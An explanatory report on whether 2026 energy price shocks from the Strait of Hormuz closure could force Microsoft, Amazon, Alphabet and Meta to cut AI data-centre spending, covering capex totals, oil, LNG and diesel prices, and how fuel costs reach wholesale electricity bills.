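# Energy prices and Big Tech's 2026 AI infrastructure spending

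## The warning of March 2026 and the spending plans it concerned

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google) and Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram) build and run data centres, buildings full of computers that store files, serve websites and, increasingly, train and run artificial intelligence (AI). These computers use a great deal of electricity. Early in 2026, the four companies planned to spend about $635 billion that year, most of it on AI. That total was about two-thirds more than they had spent in 2025.

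Then, in late February, war broke out between the United States and Israel on one side and Iran on the other. Most ships stopped using the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that studies AI trends. Oil became expensive and stayed so for most of the year.

On 30 March Melissa Otto, an analyst at the financial data company S&P Global, warned that persistently high oil prices could make the four companies revise their spending plans, and that a cut could bring down share prices everywhere. The companies later raised their plans instead. Her warning was a chain of several claims, and some of them may hold even though the chain as a whole did not.

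### What Otto said

Otto is Global Head of Visible Alpha Research. S&P Global's *Melissa Otto, CFA* lists more than 20 years of earlier work as a stock analyst and portfolio manager, covering technology and consumer companies and Asian markets. Visible Alpha, which S&P Global bought in May 2024, collects forecasts from "sell-side" analysts, who work at banks and brokers and publish research for investors. It combines their detailed models of companies' future sales, costs and investment into a "consensus" estimate for each item. A group of investment banks backs the firm and supplies much of the research, according to S&P Global (2024). By March 2025 the data covered 7,300 companies, according to S&P Global (2025). Otto's job is to track what analysts expect and how their expectations change. It does not involve forecasting oil prices, and she has no inside knowledge of Microsoft's budget.

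She spoke to Reuters in Tokyo on a Monday, and Swift, in *Big Tech's $635 billion AI spending faces energy shock test*, reported the conversation the next day, 31 March. Put in order, her argument runs like this:

1. The war keeps oil expensive for a long time.
2. Energy costs rise, and economic growth weakens because households and companies have less to spend on other things.
3. Company earnings disappoint investors.
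4. The four companies lower their capital budgets.
5. Shares fall across the board, well beyond technology.

Oil prices can affect earnings through the whole economy or through data centres' electricity bills, and Otto's quoted words cover only the first. If energy prices jump 30%, she said, "that's going to hurt consumers, that's going to hurt companies." Swift attributes a general worry about energy costs to Otto, but the sentences about data centres and their power use are the reporter's own background.

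The part of Otto's argument about earnings is the least clear. She said a pullback in spending could be the catalyst for a market fall "if in fact energy prices are not reflected in earnings." She probably meant that analysts had not yet included higher energy prices in their profit forecasts, so actual profits would fall short.

Her only unqualified claim was that a large jump in energy prices hurts consumers and companies, which most economists would accept. She said that oil could force revisions, and that these could set off a "really meaningful correction in all equity markets". (A correction is conventionally a fall of about 10% or more from a recent high.) She didn't say how likely this was, at what oil price companies would start to cut, or by how much. Swift also reported that no technology company had yet signalled a cutback.

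She was more definite about timing, saying in Swift's paraphrase that the revisions could come "in the first and second quarters". The first quarter ended on the day the story appeared, so the phrase probably refers to the results for those quarters, which companies publish in late April and late July. The April results showed no pullback in spending. Goldman (2026), a reporter at Fortune, put the four companies' combined capital spending for the quarter at more than $130 billion.

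### The note from Houston

Otto had spent the previous week at CERAWeek, a large annual energy conference in Houston, and S&P Global published her account of it on the day of the interview. *CERAWeek 2026* (Otto, 2026) is milder than the Reuters story. She writes that the technology companies "may opt to reduce" their spending this year because of the problems with energy, and postpone it to 2027 and 2028. She suggests this may explain the weak share price of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in AI data centres.

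Otto was referring to delays rather than cancellations, though this is not clear from the Reuters story alone. Postponing a data centre has the same effect on the 2026 accounts as cancelling it, but a postponed data centre still gets built and its suppliers still get their orders later.

The note is also hard to reconcile with the timetable she gave Reuters. In it, she expects the trouble with growth and inflation "for the second half of 2026 and into 2027". If weaker growth is what forces companies to cut spending, most of the damage would come after the two quarters she named. Companies can act on what they expect, and share prices move earlier still, but by her own account the April and July results would have come rather early to show the full effect.

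Otto relied on oil executives for the view that markets had underrated the shock. Chevron's chief executive, Mike Wirth, surprised the audience by saying that current expectations did not fully account for the loss of supply. He called the market very uncertain and said that rebuilding the world's inventories would take time even after the war ended. Shell's chief executive, Wael Sawan, pointed to the summer, when demand usually spikes, especially for gas. Many others at the conference implied that the conflict might drag on.

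These executives know the physical oil trade better than almost anyone, but their companies earn more when oil prices are high. Otto reports that analysts had raised their revenue and profit estimates for the large oil companies since the blockage began. In her account, Wirth and Sawan discuss supply, prices and growth, but neither says that Microsoft or Meta will build less, which is Otto's own inference.

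The technology executives Otto quotes from the same conference had other complaints. Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, said that the United States led in AI models and chips but had invested too little in energy. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, talked about local residents' concerns over electricity, water, jobs and taxes. Otto also raises the opposite possibility, that the "deep pockets" of technology firms might pay for an expansion of American energy infrastructure.

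Other observers doubted the link. In the second week of the war, the technology news site The Information wrote that neither oil nor gasoline was directly connected to the AI build-out, since power companies rarely burn oil to make electricity. Epoch AI concluded on 10 April that a long crisis in the strait probably would not derail the build-out, though it could slow data centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

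### Capital expenditure, guidance and the two kinds of year

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on things it will use for years. For these companies, that means data centres, servers and power systems (Angelo, 2026, *Big Tech’s $630 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden’s economy, unsettling investors*). In the last quarter of 2025, about 60% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure was on servers and 40% on data centres and networking equipment.

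If a company buys servers for $10 billion and expects them to last five years, it pays the full amount at once but subtracts $2 billion from profit in each of those years. This yearly charge is called depreciation. Alphabet's depreciation rose from $15.3 billion in 2024 to $21.1 billion in 2025. On the company's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, finance chief Anat Ashkenazi told investors to expect it to grow faster in 2026.

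Electricity, by contrast, is a running cost, so a company subtracts all of it from profit in the period when it uses the power. Ashkenazi named energy alongside depreciation as a source of pressure on profits. A higher power bill does not directly add to capex. It can change a capital budget only by reducing the company's profit and cash, or by making a planned data centre look like a worse investment.

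Guidance is a company's non-binding public forecast of its spending or results, which companies usually update every quarter. Amazon (2026) listed energy prices among the many factors that could disrupt its results, along with exchange rates and geopolitics, when it gave its guidance on 5 February, more than three weeks before the war. Such wording is routine, so finding it again in a later release would prove little.

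Amazon, Alphabet and Meta plan by the calendar year. Microsoft's fiscal year runs from July to June, so its fiscal 2026 ended midway through calendar 2026. A combined total for the four requires either estimating Microsoft's spending for the calendar year or adding figures that cover different periods.

### What made up the $635 billion

Three of the four companies published a spending figure for 2026. Meta published first, in late January, and *Hyperscaler Capex 2026* (Chalfin and Pugh, 2026) gives its range as $115 billion to $135 billion. Alphabet and Amazon followed in the first week of February. For Microsoft, only analysts' estimates and the company's recent spending were available. The Decoder's *Big Tech commits at least $610 billion to AI* uses $105 billion, while Richter's *AMZN, GOOG, MSFT, META, ORCL Plan $700 Billion in Largely AI-Related Capex* gives $145 billion to $150 billion.

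| Company | Spent in 2025 | Figure for 2026 | Origin of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $131.8 billion | about $200 billion | company guidance |
| Alphabet | $91.4 billion | $175–185 billion | company guidance |
| Meta | about $71 billion | $115–135 billion | company guidance |
| Microsoft | about $65 billion (year to June 2025) | $105–150 billion | outside estimates |

Swift gives no breakdown of the $635 billion, but it was probably close to the most that the companies said they might spend. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta total $505 billion at the midpoints of their ranges, which leaves $130 billion for Microsoft, and $520 billion at the top, which leaves $115 billion. The lower Microsoft figure fits better with S&P Global's estimates. *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) puts Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft together at $495 billion, which implies $110 billion to $120 billion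 for Microsoft. The lower figure also fits a rough average of the consensus for Microsoft's two overlapping fiscal years, about $100 billion for the year to June 2026 and $130 billion for the next.

Much of the difference among the totals circulating that February comes from the figures used for Microsoft. The company spent $72.4 billion in the six months to December (Fortune, 2026), including $37.5 billion in the last three. Four quarters at that latest pace would total $150 billion, but the consensus for its whole fiscal year was about $105 billion. The most likely reason for the gap is that Microsoft's headline capex includes finance leases, long rental contracts that accountants treat much like purchases, while many analysts count only the cash it pays for property and equipment. Amazon reports the two separately, so its $131.8 billion for 2025 excludes $2.9 billion of property acquired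 under finance leases.

With Microsoft at $105 billion, the four companies' total is $610 billion. The Decoder took that total from Bloomberg, but *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) gives $650 billion for the same four companies. *Big Tech’s quarter in four charts* (Varghese and Rooprai, Reuters, 2026) gives more than $630 billion.

Most of the totals near or above $700 billion add a fifth company, the software and cloud firm Oracle, at $42 billion to $50 billion. With Oracle included, Futurum Group's *AI Capex 2026* (2026) gives a total of $660 billion to $690 billion, and Chalfin and Pugh give about $750 billion. S&P Global's *Environmental Commodity Growth; Hyperscalers’ AI Investment; and Partnership’s Trend Insights* (2026), published in February, gives the company's second total, over $700 billion for the "top five". Buchbinder's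 *Hyperscalers Plan to Live Up to Their Name* (2026) also includes Oracle, but it keeps every company on its own fiscal year and says only that the sum will exceed $600 billion.

The comparison figures also need some care. Swift compares the $635 billion with $383 billion for 2025 and $80 billion for 2019, which makes the 2026 plan nearly eight times the 2019 level. But in January, *Microsoft and Meta earnings preview* (Otto, 2026) gave the same $383 billion for five companies, with Apple as the fifth. It is unclear whether the $635 billion also includes Apple. Apple spends little compared with the others, so the growth rate would not change much. Some of the money is also for things other than AI. The news site GeekWire pointed out that Amazon's $200 billion covers the whole company, including its retail warehouses and delivery network.

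The plans were new, and that matters more than their exact total. In late January, analysts still expected the five companies to spend just under $500 billion in 2026. *Alphabet and Amazon earnings review and outlook* (Otto, 2026) reports that analysts raised their forecast for Alphabet alone from $120 billion to $179 billion after its February announcement. The companies could have cut $100 billion from their plans in the spring and still spent more than analysts had expected at the start of the year.

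Many shareholders might have welcomed a spending cut. About three days before the war, Otto described their mood in Axios' *Market looks to perennial darling Nvidia to settle AI fears* (2026): "Whoa, that's cash that we're not getting." Buchbinder describes the companies as walking a tightrope, since spending too little could suggest doubts about AI and spending too much could destroy value for shareholders. The last step of Otto's argument depends on investors seeing a cut as bad news, and in February it was not obvious that they would.

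### What would count as the warning coming true

The warning can be tested only if oil stays expensive through the second quarter. Otto set no threshold, but the word "persistently" rules out a spike of a few weeks.

At least one of the four companies then has to lower or postpone its 2026 spending in the April or July results. A postponement counts because Otto's Houston note describes one. A company's new guidance is fairly compared only with its own guidance from the winter, since totals from different sources can differ by $100 billion even when no plans have changed. Otto's next consensus figure for 2026, in *Microsoft and Meta earnings previews* (Otto, 2026), dated 24 April, is $622 billion, down from $635 billion. At least part of that drop must come from how the totals were calculated, because her figure for 2025 also fell, from $383 billion to $379 billion, and a war in 2026 cannot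 have reduced spending in 2025.

A spending cut would support the warning only if the company's explanation or results showed that energy costs, or weaker demand that plausibly follows from them, contributed to it. Ashkenazi said in February that the supply of equipment, the price of components and the timing of payments could all change Alphabet's reported capex. If a company spends less because its chips arrive late, or because it gives in to shareholders who already disliked the spending in February, the cut is not evidence that oil prices had an effect.

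Finally, broad share indexes have to fall by about 10% or more after the cut and in response to it. If shares drop because of the war while the budgets stay in place, that supports only the ordinary view that oil shocks are bad for markets. If oil stays expensive while the companies raise their budgets, Otto's claim about what could happen is not strictly disproved, but the link from energy prices to AI spending was much weaker than she feared.

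## What the closure of the Strait of Hormuz did to oil, gas and diesel prices

Otto's argument began with a war that keeps oil expensive for a long time, and a war did keep it expensive for most of 2026. Brent, the main international benchmark price of crude oil, averaged $69 a barrel in 2025 and will probably average about $97 in 2026. American diesel reached a record price in September. Natural gas became much more expensive in Europe and Asia but slightly cheaper in the United States. Her example of a 30% jump in energy prices fits oil and foreign gas, but not American gas. About 40% of American electricity comes from gas and at most 1% from oil, so American power stations mostly avoided the price increases.

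### What stopped moving

Before the war, nearly 20% of the world's oil supply passed through the Strait of Hormuz, according to the May 2026 edition of the *Short-Term Energy Outlook*, the monthly energy market forecast from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA).

The closure also cut off about a fifth of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled to a liquid so that ships can carry it. Most of the lost supply came from Ras Laffan, a single site in Qatar. On 4 March the state company QatarEnergy declared force majeure, which legally excuses a seller from deliveries because of events beyond its control. According to the EIA's *International LNG prices rise amid Strait of Hormuz closure* (2026), ship trackers detected no loaded LNG tanker crossing the strait between 1 March and 24 April.

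Without tankers to load, oil producers soon filled their storage tanks and had to close wells, which the industry calls shutting in production. The seven Gulf countries in the EIA's count pumped 25.2 million barrels a day in February. In April they shut in about 10.5 million of that, or 42%. Kuwait lost about 80% of its output and Iraq 73%. Saudi Arabia lost 29%, because it could send some oil through a pipeline to Yanbu, a Red Sea port. Shut-in production peaked in May at 10.9 million barrels a day.

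A shortage of this size raises prices a great deal because neither buyers nor sellers can adjust quickly. A trucking company with deliveries to make keeps buying diesel, and new wells take time to drill. The EIA estimated that even American shale producers, who react faster than most, take several months to increase output when prices rise. Until output increases, prices have to rise far enough to make some buyers use less. The EIA expected this drop in use to occur mainly in Asia, which depends most on Gulf oil. By May it had cut its forecast for growth in world oil demand in 2026 from 1.2 million barrels a day to 0.2 million.

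Oil in storage covered part of the gap. The world had entered the year with too much oil, and in January the EIA expected stocks to grow by 2.8 million barrels a day in 2026. In May it expected them to shrink by 8.5 million barrels a day in the second quarter, but by September it estimated that they had shrunk by only 3.9 million. Producers had shut in about as much oil as the EIA expected, so probably either the world consumed less than expected or countries outside the Gulf produced more. These estimates are rough, and the EIA revises them heavily. In September it estimated that stocks had fallen by 400 million barrels since the start of the year.

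The size of those stocks helps to explain why prices did not simply follow lost production:

| Month in 2026 | Gulf production shut in (million barrels a day) | Average Brent spot price |
|---|---|---|
| February | none | $71 |
| April | 10.5 | $117 |
| July | 5.0 | $84 |
| August | 5.8 | $91 |
| September | 4.8 | $114 |
| October | 2.5 | $124 |

Oil cost more in October than in April, although producers had restored about three-quarters of the lost output. The EIA attributed this to low stocks, attacks on tankers, a shortage of available ships and high freight costs, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *EIA, petrol fiyatı tahminlerini üst üste dördüncü ayda da yükseltti*. In the spring, refiners could draw on months of surplus oil. By autumn much of that surplus was gone, so a smaller interruption could raise prices as much.

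### Brent from March to December

Brent crude has two prices. The spot price is what a buyer pays for a physical cargo delivered soon. The futures price, which most news reports use, is what traders agree on now for delivery in a later month. The two are normally close, but in early April the spot price was almost $30 a barrel higher because refiners were competing for the few cargoes they could get quickly.

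Brent cost about $72 just before the war began on 28 February. On 9 March it came close to $120 during the day. It closed at $94, about 50% higher than at the start of the year, according to KeyFacts Energy's *EIA releases latest Short-Term Energy Outlook amid Middle East conflict* (2026). On 27 March, the last trading day before Otto's interview, futures settled at $112.57.

The spot price peaked at $138 on 7 April. The United States announced a ceasefire around then, and prices fell. But tankers stayed away, partly from fear of attack and partly because the United States had started its own blockade of Iranian oil. Brent was back at $118 on 29 April and reached $126 the next day, around when the four companies published their first-quarter results.

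The price of oil depended heavily on how long the closure would last, and nobody knew. In May the EIA assumed that ships would start to return at the end of that month. It calculated that a delay of one more month would add over $20 to the price of a barrel in the near term.

The delay was about two weeks. Swagath (2026), in *Brent crude falls after US and Iran agree on Strait of Hormuz*, reported that oil prices fell significantly on 15 June, when American and Iranian officials agreed to end hostilities and reopen the strait. Stranded tankers began to leave the Gulf. On 24 June Brent settled at $73.74, its lowest since before the war (AsiaOne, *Brent settles at lowest since before start of Iran war*, 2026). If the agreement had held, the shock would have lasted less than four months, and the high prices would be hard to call persistent.

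It collapsed in July. Iran attacked tankers in the strait, and the United States renewed its blockade. Prices rose again on 11 August after Iran said the strait would stay shut, according to Oil & Gas 360's *Oil prices settle up* (2026). The routes around the strait were no longer safe either. Attacks on Saudi shipments through the Bab el-Mandeb, the passage at the southern end of the Red Sea, helped cut exports from Yanbu by about half in August.

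In September attackers hit the East-West pipeline, which had been supplying Yanbu with more than 5 million barrels a day for export. The spot price reached $131 on 15 September, according to the EIA's October outlook, and eased after the pipeline partly reopened a week later.

The spot price averaged $124 in October, the highest monthly average of the year and, after adjusting for inflation, the highest since July 2022. Futures stayed lower. Their highest close since April was $117.64, for the expiring December contract on 30 October. EconoTimes' *December Brent Posts Highest Close Since April Amid Oman Tanker Attack* (2026), which cites the news agency Reuters, gives $113.43 for the January contract, which was more actively traded by then. Traders evidently expected oil to become easier to get.

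On 13 November the International Energy Agency, which advises mostly oil-importing countries, said that oil supply would exceed demand in the fourth quarter because Middle Eastern exports were recovering faster than consumption, according to BNN Bloomberg's *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* (2026). Gulf exports in October were still 26% below their pre-war level, but Brent had fallen to about $92.61 a barrel by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Crude Rises in Later Snapshot as IEA Sees Fourth-Quarter Surplus* (2026). AsiaOne's *Oil falls and marks first monthly loss since June* (2026) reported that November was the first month since June in which oil prices fell.

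The attacks have continued. Five tankers hit mines in the strait on 30 November and 1 December, according to Ship & Bunker's *Oil Gains As Iran Sabre-Rattling Intensifies But Hormuz Flows Remain Intact* (2026). President Trump said that Washington no longer saw a need for an agreement with Iran. Brent rose, but only to $95.43 on 2 December, according to AsiaOne's *Oil extends rally as mounting attacks on Gulf shipping raise supply concerns* (2026). That is still about a third more than before the war. Analysts at the bank ING thought much higher prices unlikely because oil was still leaving the Gulf and a surplus was building up for 2027.

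Otto's condition therefore held for most of the year, but not in June and July. Oil was near its peak when the companies reported in April, but it fell almost to its pre-war price in June and averaged only $84 in July, when they reported again. The worst months of the second wave came after both of the dates she had named.

### Diesel

American drivers paid an average of $6.29 a gallon for diesel in September, compared with $4.35 for gasoline. Diesel prices hit record highs that month, according to MarineLink's *As Global Stockpiles Dry Up, US EIA Rises Oil Price Forecast* (2026).

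Crude oil accounted for less than half of the price of diesel in September. A barrel holds 42 gallons, so at the month's average of $114 a barrel, the crude in a gallon cost about $2.70. Refiners' margins added more than $2. This margin, called the crack spread, is the difference between the price of a fuel and the price of the crude used to make it. Taxes, transport and the retailer's share made up the rest.

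Margins were so high because the world was short of refineries as well as crude. The war kept diesel from Saudi and Kuwaiti refineries off the market. Russian refineries were also out of action, and China supplied less diesel. American refiners could earn more by selling abroad, so they exported more and left less at home. In September, East Coast stocks of diesel and similar fuels were 32% below their five-year seasonal average. The diesel shortage also raised crude prices, because refiners bid more for crude to make more diesel.

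The United States exports more diesel than it imports, but this did little to protect American buyers. Diesel is easy to ship, so a refiner in Texas will not sell it at home for much less than a customer overseas would pay. The same is true of crude. On 1 December, Brent and the American benchmark, West Texas Intermediate, both rose by almost 5%, settling at $94.79 and $86.41 respectively, according to EconoTimes' *Brent Settles at $94.79 as Hormuz Shipping Risks Lift Oil Prices* (2026).

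The EIA expects diesel to average about $4.50 a gallon in 2027. For the four companies, diesel is mostly a cost of running trucks and construction machinery.

### Why American gas did not follow

In the week ending 24 April, the European gas benchmark, TTF, stood at $14.80 per million British thermal units (MMBtu, a measure of heat content), 35% higher than before the closure. The benchmark for north-east Asia, JKM, was up 51% at $16.02. Over the same period the American benchmark, Henry Hub, fell by 9%. In May the EIA expected Henry Hub to average $3.50 for the year, less than a quarter of the April JKM price.

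Such a gap could not last in the oil market, because traders would buy oil where it was cheap and ship it to where it was expensive. Gas can cross an ocean only after an export terminal has liquefied it, and the American terminals were almost full. In March they exported 17.9 billion cubic feet a day, or 94% of the maximum the Department of Energy allowed. They could add only about 1 billion cubic feet a day, less than 1% of American gas production, while the closure had cut supply by over 10 billion.

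Once export terminals are running at capacity, a higher price in Tokyo makes each cargo more profitable but doesn't increase demand for gas at Henry Hub in Louisiana. Europe and Asia had to compete for the remaining cargoes. European stores were 28% full at the end of winter, compared with a five-year average of 41%, so Europe had a lot of gas to buy before the next winter.

The full terminals explain why American gas prices did not rise, but they do not explain the 9% drop. Most of that drop was probably seasonal, since Americans stop heating their homes in spring and gas stores were well stocked.

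Over a longer period, expensive oil may have made American gas cheaper. In the Permian Basin, the largest American oil field, companies drill for oil, but the same wells also produce gas, even when demand for gas is low. At one trading point in west Texas, the average gas price was below zero in eight of the nine months before May because there were too few pipelines to take the gas away. High oil prices encouraged more of this drilling. In January the EIA expected American oil production to fall to 13.3 million barrels a day in 2027, but by October it expected 14.3 million.

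Oil prices were only part of the reason for the extra gas. Permian wells are producing more gas per barrel of oil as they age, and a new pipeline out of the region opened earlier than the EIA had expected. In January the EIA forecast that American gas production would grow by about 1% a year. By September it was forecasting growth of 4.5 billion cubic feet a day in 2026 and slightly more in 2027, or nearly 4% a year.

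### How the forecasts changed

The EIA's forecasts show how far oil and American gas prices have diverged. The March figures are from its first outlook after the war began (EIA, 2026).

| Date of forecast | Brent, 2026 | Brent, 2027 | Henry Hub, 2026 | Henry Hub, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | $56 | $54 | $3.46 | $4.59 |
| March | $79 | $64 | $3.76 | $3.85 |
| May | $95 | $79 | $3.50 | $3.18 |
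| September | $91 | $74 | $3.43 | $3.28 |
| October | $96 | $84 | $3.48 | $3.16 |

In November the EIA raised its Brent forecasts again, to $97.44 for 2026 and $85.78 for 2027. The 2026 forecast is 74% higher than the one it made in January, while its October forecast for Henry Hub is almost exactly the same as January's.

January is a slightly misleading baseline for gas, because the EIA raised its 2026 Henry Hub forecast from $3.46 to $4.31 on 10 February, more than two weeks before the war. It had assumed a mild January, and probably raised the forecast because of a severe winter storm. American gas has turned out about 19% cheaper than that last pre-war forecast. The war explains little of the difference, because the weather affected prices in the first months of 2026 more than events in the Gulf did. But the figures make it unlikely that the closure raised American gas prices.

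### What could reconnect American gas with world prices

New export terminals are the most likely route. In April the EIA expected about 2.4 billion cubic feet a day of authorised export capacity to start up by the end of 2026, all of it at Golden Pass and Corpus Christi on the Texas coast. Golden Pass shipped its first cargo that month. The Department of Energy also allowed two existing terminals to export a further 0.6 billion cubic feet a day between them. Companies can't do much to speed this up in response to a war, because terminals take years to build. In October the EIA forecast that American LNG exports would rise from 15 billion cubic feet a day in 2025 to 18 billion in 2026 and 19 billion in 2027.

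A new export terminal raises American gas prices by adding a lot of demand. But if it runs at full capacity from the start, American prices still won't move with foreign ones. They would do so only if the terminals had spare capacity. Exporters would then keep buying American gas until the gap between American and foreign prices just covered the cost of liquefying and shipping it, and a crisis in the Gulf would raise the price at Henry Hub within days.

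Before the war, the EIA expected the first of these effects in 2027, when exports and power stations would need more gas than producers could add and the Henry Hub price would rise by a third to $4.59. It has since cut that forecast to $2.88, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *EIA Nov. STEO Cuts 2027 Henry Hub Price to $2.88* (2026). It made the last 28 cents of the cut in November, after a warm start to the month left more gas in storage. On this forecast, American gas will stay cheap until at least 2028.

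The forecast has moved by $1.71 in ten months, so it deserves some caution. Gas prices could be higher than forecast if a cold winter empties gas storage or data centres need more electricity than the EIA assumes. Cheaper oil could also raise gas prices, because companies would drill fewer oil wells in the Permian, and those wells also produce gas. This effect would probably be small, because the EIA expects Brent to fall to about $77 by the end of 2027, still well above the $54 at which it had expected American oil production to shrink.

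## How fuel prices reach a data centre's electricity bill

Fuel prices affect a data centre's electricity bill mainly through the wholesale power market, where gas matters a great deal and oil very little. A lasting 30% rise in American gas prices would add about $7 to the fuel cost of a megawatt-hour (MWh), the electricity that 1 megawatt (MW) of equipment uses in an hour.

American natural gas prices did not rise like that in 2026. Electricity still became much more expensive in the Mid-Atlantic states, mostly because of a winter storm, overloaded power lines and demand from data centres.

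### How a wholesale power price forms

In most of the United States, a grid operator runs an auction each day for every hour of the next day. Power plant owners offer electricity at prices close to their running costs, which for gas and coal plants are mostly fuel. The operator accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough to meet demand. The offer from the last plant it needs, called the marginal plant, sets the price for every plant running in that hour.

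Suppose a region needs 100 gigawatts (GW) at six in the evening. Nuclear, hydro, wind and solar plants offer 50 GW at less than $15 per MWh, efficient gas plants offer 40 GW at $27, and older gas plants offer 20 GW at $38. The grid operator needs half of the older plants' capacity, so every plant it uses receives the older plants' price of $38. If fuel makes up $34 of that and gas becomes 30% more expensive, the price rises to about $48. The nuclear plants also receive $48, although their costs have not changed.

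Gas plants set the power price in most hours in most regional markets, according to the EIA's *U.S. wholesale day-ahead electricity prices rose in 2025* (2026). Gas therefore influences power prices out of proportion to its 40% share of American electricity.

Grid operators usually call on oil plants last because their fuel is expensive. A barrel of crude contains about 5.8 MMBtu of heat, so at $95 a barrel, oil costs about $16 per MMBtu, nearly five times as much as US natural gas. A typical oil plant would spend more than $160 on fuel for each MWh it generated. Operators mostly use these plants in extreme weather, when nearly everything else is already running or gas is short.

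In those few hours, though, oil can set the price for everyone. This happens often enough to affect average prices on the grid run by PJM Interconnection, which serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., and covers northern Virginia, one of the world's main data centre hubs. The *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, attributes $4.08 of the average price per MWh in the first half of 2026 to oil, up from $2.44 a year earlier. Some of that increase came from a January storm, before the war. Even if the war had caused the whole $1.64 increase, it would have added only about 2% of the average price of $72.54.

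### From the gas price to the power price

A power plant's heat rate is the amount of fuel it burns per unit of electricity, so:

fuel cost per MWh = heat rate × gas price

An efficient gas plant burns about 7 MMBtu of gas to generate one MWh of electricity. Since a MWh equals about 3.4 MMBtu, the plant turns nearly half of its fuel's energy into electricity.

| Gas benchmark | Gas price per MMBtu | Fuel cost per MWh | Added by a 30% rise in gas |
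|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Hub (United States) | $3.43 | $24 | $7 |
| TTF (Europe) | $14.80 | $104 | $31 |
| JKM (north-east Asia) | $16.02 | $112 | $34 |

The Henry Hub price is the EIA's September forecast for the whole of 2026, and the other two are from late April. Less efficient plants are more sensitive to gas prices. Monitoring Analytics uses a heat rate of 8 for the gas plants that ran during the January storm. At that rate, a 30% rise in the American gas price adds about $8.

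The formula is better at estimating the size of the effect than at predicting the power price in a particular month. In July, New England's power plants paid an average of $2.71 for gas, according to ISO Newswire's *Monthly wholesale electricity prices and demand in New England, July 2026* (2026). An efficient plant would have spent $19 per MWh on fuel, but power sold for $54.66. Less efficient plants set the price in busy hours, and plants have costs other than fuel. Gas was about $1.50 cheaper than in July 2025, which should have lowered the power price by about $11, but it fell by less than $6. In June, gas was 10% cheaper than a year earlier, but power was 7% more expensive, according to ISO Newswire's *Monthly wholesale electricity prices and demand in New England, June 2026* (2026).

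Power companies also switch fuels, which limits how far expensive gas can push up the price of power. The Henry Hub gas price rose by 56% in 2025, to an average of $3.52, and wholesale power prices went up at most major trading hubs. But EIA data show that gas plants produced 3% less electricity that year, while coal plants produced 11% more and solar plants 32% more. When gas became slightly cheaper in 2026, power companies switched back, and coal plants produced 11% less in the first half of the year.

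The 2025 increase in gas prices also helps test Otto's concern. It was almost twice the 30% jump she described, and gas is the fuel that actually sets American power prices. A few weeks after the increase ended, the four companies announced plans to spend about two-thirds more in 2026. Gas had been unusually cheap in 2024, so prices did not reach an extraordinary level. Still, the companies' plans suggest that a rise of this size would not, by itself, make them cut their budgets.

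### The rest of the bill

A power bill also covers things that have little to do with fuel. Monitoring Analytics splits up the average wholesale cost of power in PJM from January to July:

| Cost per MWh | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | $51.51 | $75.47 |
| Capacity | $8.11 | $19.34 |
| Transmission | $18.24 | $19.38 |
| Other services and administration | $1.71 | $2.34 |
| Total | $79.57 | $116.53 |

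The energy line covers the electricity itself and is the only large item that changes with fuel prices. Gas accounted for about 40% of PJM's energy price in the first half of 2026, so a 30% rise in gas prices would have added about $9 per MWh, or 7% of the total cost.

Capacity charges pay power plants for promising to be available when the grid needs them. A plant receives this money even when it does not run, and when it does run, it also receives the energy price. Transmission charges pay for high-voltage lines. Local utilities add the cost of their own wires and services, so a customer's final bill is higher than the wholesale total.

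Many data centres do not buy electricity at wholesale prices. In much of the American South-East, for example, a single utility owns the power plants and sells electricity at rates that a state regulator has approved. Most of these utilities have a fuel adjustment, a separate charge that rises or falls with their fuel costs, usually after a delay of several months.

A data centre that pays its utility's average fuel cost is much less affected by the cost of running the marginal plant. If the utility makes 40% of its electricity from gas, a 30% rise in the gas price adds only about $3 per MWh, compared with $7 in a market where gas sets the price in every hour. The delay before fuel costs reach customers' bills also spreads a short price spike over a longer period.

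### What American power prices did during the war

Energy in PJM was most expensive in January, before the war started. It averaged $155 per MWh that month, when Winter Storm Fern hit, then fell to $82 in February and $40 in March, the first full month of the war. In April, when Brent averaged $117 a barrel, energy cost $44 per MWh, less than in the previous October or November.

In July, oil was much cheaper than in April, but the price of energy in PJM rose to $87. PJM's customers used 16% more electricity than in June, so summer heat probably explains much of the increase.

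Data centres contributed to the rise in PJM's total cost in the first quarter, from $77.78 to $136.53 per MWh, but the storm was probably the larger cause. The total fell from $191 in January to $85 in March, while data centres kept running. This timing makes some of the year's headlines misleading, including Bloomberg's *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid* (2026), which attributes the rise to demand from data centres.

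Overloaded lines did more than fuel to raise PJM's energy price. The average for the first half of the year was $20.79 higher than in 2025, with $9.43 of the increase coming from transmission constraint penalty factors and $4.28 from gas. When a power line reaches its limit and no plant can relieve it, PJM may let the flow exceed the limit, but it then applies a penalty to the price, by default up to $2,000 per MWh.

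PJM often triggers these penalties by lowering a line's limit in its software, typically by 5%. PJM's market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, considers about 94% of the resulting penalties wrong. If it is right, PJM's customers paid billions of dollars because of an operating practice unrelated to fuel prices.

Congestion is especially expensive around Washington and Baltimore. Day-ahead prices there rose by 30% in the first half of the year, or 75% including the storm days, according to CBRE's *Market Intelligence* (2026). Traders expect the problem to last, and are paying $14 to $15 more per MWh for 2027 to 2030 power in these areas than at PJM's western trading hub.

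Before the summer, the EIA forecast that American wholesale power prices would average $45 per MWh, $4 less than in summer 2025, according to the American Public Power Association. It expected prices to fall by 46% in the Northwest, where there was plenty of water for hydropower, and by about 30% in California. It expected slight increases only in PJM and New England, according to Utility Dive (2026).

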